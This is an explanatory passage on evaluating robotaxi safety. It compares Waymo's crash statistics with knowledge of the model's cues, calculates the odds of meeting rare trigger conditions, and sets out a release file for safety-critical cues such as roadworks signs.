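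The problem returned after the first recall, so fixing the known incidents was not enough. That doesn't show that the earlier repair targeted the wrong cause. The repair may have worked for ramps but not for lanes on the freeway itself, or the November closures may have looked different.

### Do developers need to know the cues?

A developer could reasonably argue that only the results matter. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Human drivers get a licence without proving which cues they use. The methods for finding a model's cues are also imperfect, so a developer who waited for a complete explanation might delay a car that prevents injuries.

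This is strong evidence about injury crashes on the roads where the cars drove, even though it comes from the company. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which are too rare for a precise comparison. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to have only about three over this distance.

The other side of the argument concerns rare conditions. If a trigger occurs at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of never meeting it in m miles is

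P(no encounter) = e^(−rm)

For a trigger that occurs once per billion miles, rm is 0.27 and the chance is about 76%.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance of never meeting it in 270 million miles |
|---|---|
| Once per 10 million miles | Almost zero |
| Once per 100 million miles | 7% |
| Once per 300 million miles | 41% |
| Once per billion miles | 76% |
| Once per 10 billion miles | 97% |

A fleet would have to drive about 3 billion miles to have a 95% chance of encountering the once-per-billion-mile trigger at least once. Fleets have even less exposure to conditions found only on freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways, a trigger that occurs once per 100 million freeway miles would also have had a 76%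 chance of never appearing.

A fleet is more likely to encounter some rare trigger than any particular one. If there were 100 triggers, each occurring once per billion miles, a fleet would expect about 27 encounters with them in 270 million miles. A good crash record is therefore evidence that rare triggers cause little harm in total, as long as the future resembles the past. But it doesn't identify the triggers the fleet hasn't encountered, and their frequency can change. If road authorities adopt a new warning sign, a scene that occurred once per billion miles could become common. A software update can also change which cues the model uses, and a record collected over several years combines results from many versions.

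The cars met freeway closures repeatedly, so the closures are a poor example of a trigger too rare to meet. They show instead that crash statistics can leave out dangerous driving. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, however close the workers were. A developer who relies on outcomes should therefore count events like these as well as crashes.

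Outcomes are a better guide than knowledge of the cues to whether a system is safer overall than human drivers under current conditions. Knowing the cues matters more when something is about to change, such as the city, the season, the software or the road signs, because past results may no longer apply. It is also hard to repair a fault reliably without knowing its cause. Since no developer can explain every reaction, developers should focus first on the cues whose failure could kill someone.

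### What a release file should contain

A developer can collect this evidence in a release file, with one entry for each safety-critical cue. The table shows what an entry might contain for a roadworks sign.

| Part of the entry | Example for a roadworks sign |
|---|---|
| Required reaction | Slow down for the sign, by day and night, whether or not there are cones |
| Rival cues | Cones, a narrower lane, work vehicles and the map, with counts of how often each appears without the sign |
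| Intervention tests | The change in speed when testers add or remove the sign and each rival, compared with the change from noise |
| Sensors | Results with each sensor blanked, and with the sensors in conflict |
| Known triggering conditions | Signs partly hidden, turned away or left out after the work ends, and what the car does in each case |
| Repairs | What changed, and results on fresh scenes and on scenes the old version handled well |
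| Fleet exposure | How many signs without cones the cars have met, and how often they failed to slow |
| Open questions | Rivals that nobody has tested, and places where the evidence doesn't apply |
| Limits on release | Roads, speeds and weather the evidence covers, and the events that would stop operation there |

The pass mark should depend on how often the car will meet the situation and how serious a failure would be. Suppose a car meets a sign without cones once every 10,000 miles, and testers record 300 correct reactions in a row. The failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or one failure per million miles. If the developer can accept only one per 100 million miles, the failure rate has to be below 0.01%, and showing that would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

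A team won't stage 30,000 roadworks, but it could use fleet recordings and a simulator checked against real scenes, or add a backup that doesn't depend on the same cue, such as a list of closures from the road authority. If the backup independently caught 99% of the model's failures, the original 300 tests would be enough. The file would then need evidence for that 99%, including how often the list is out of date.

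After retraining, the team has to repeat the tests, because the new version may use different cues. Each entry in the test record should name the software version and sensors. Someone other than the person who made the repair should approve the release, and should have the authority to restrict the car to certain roads.
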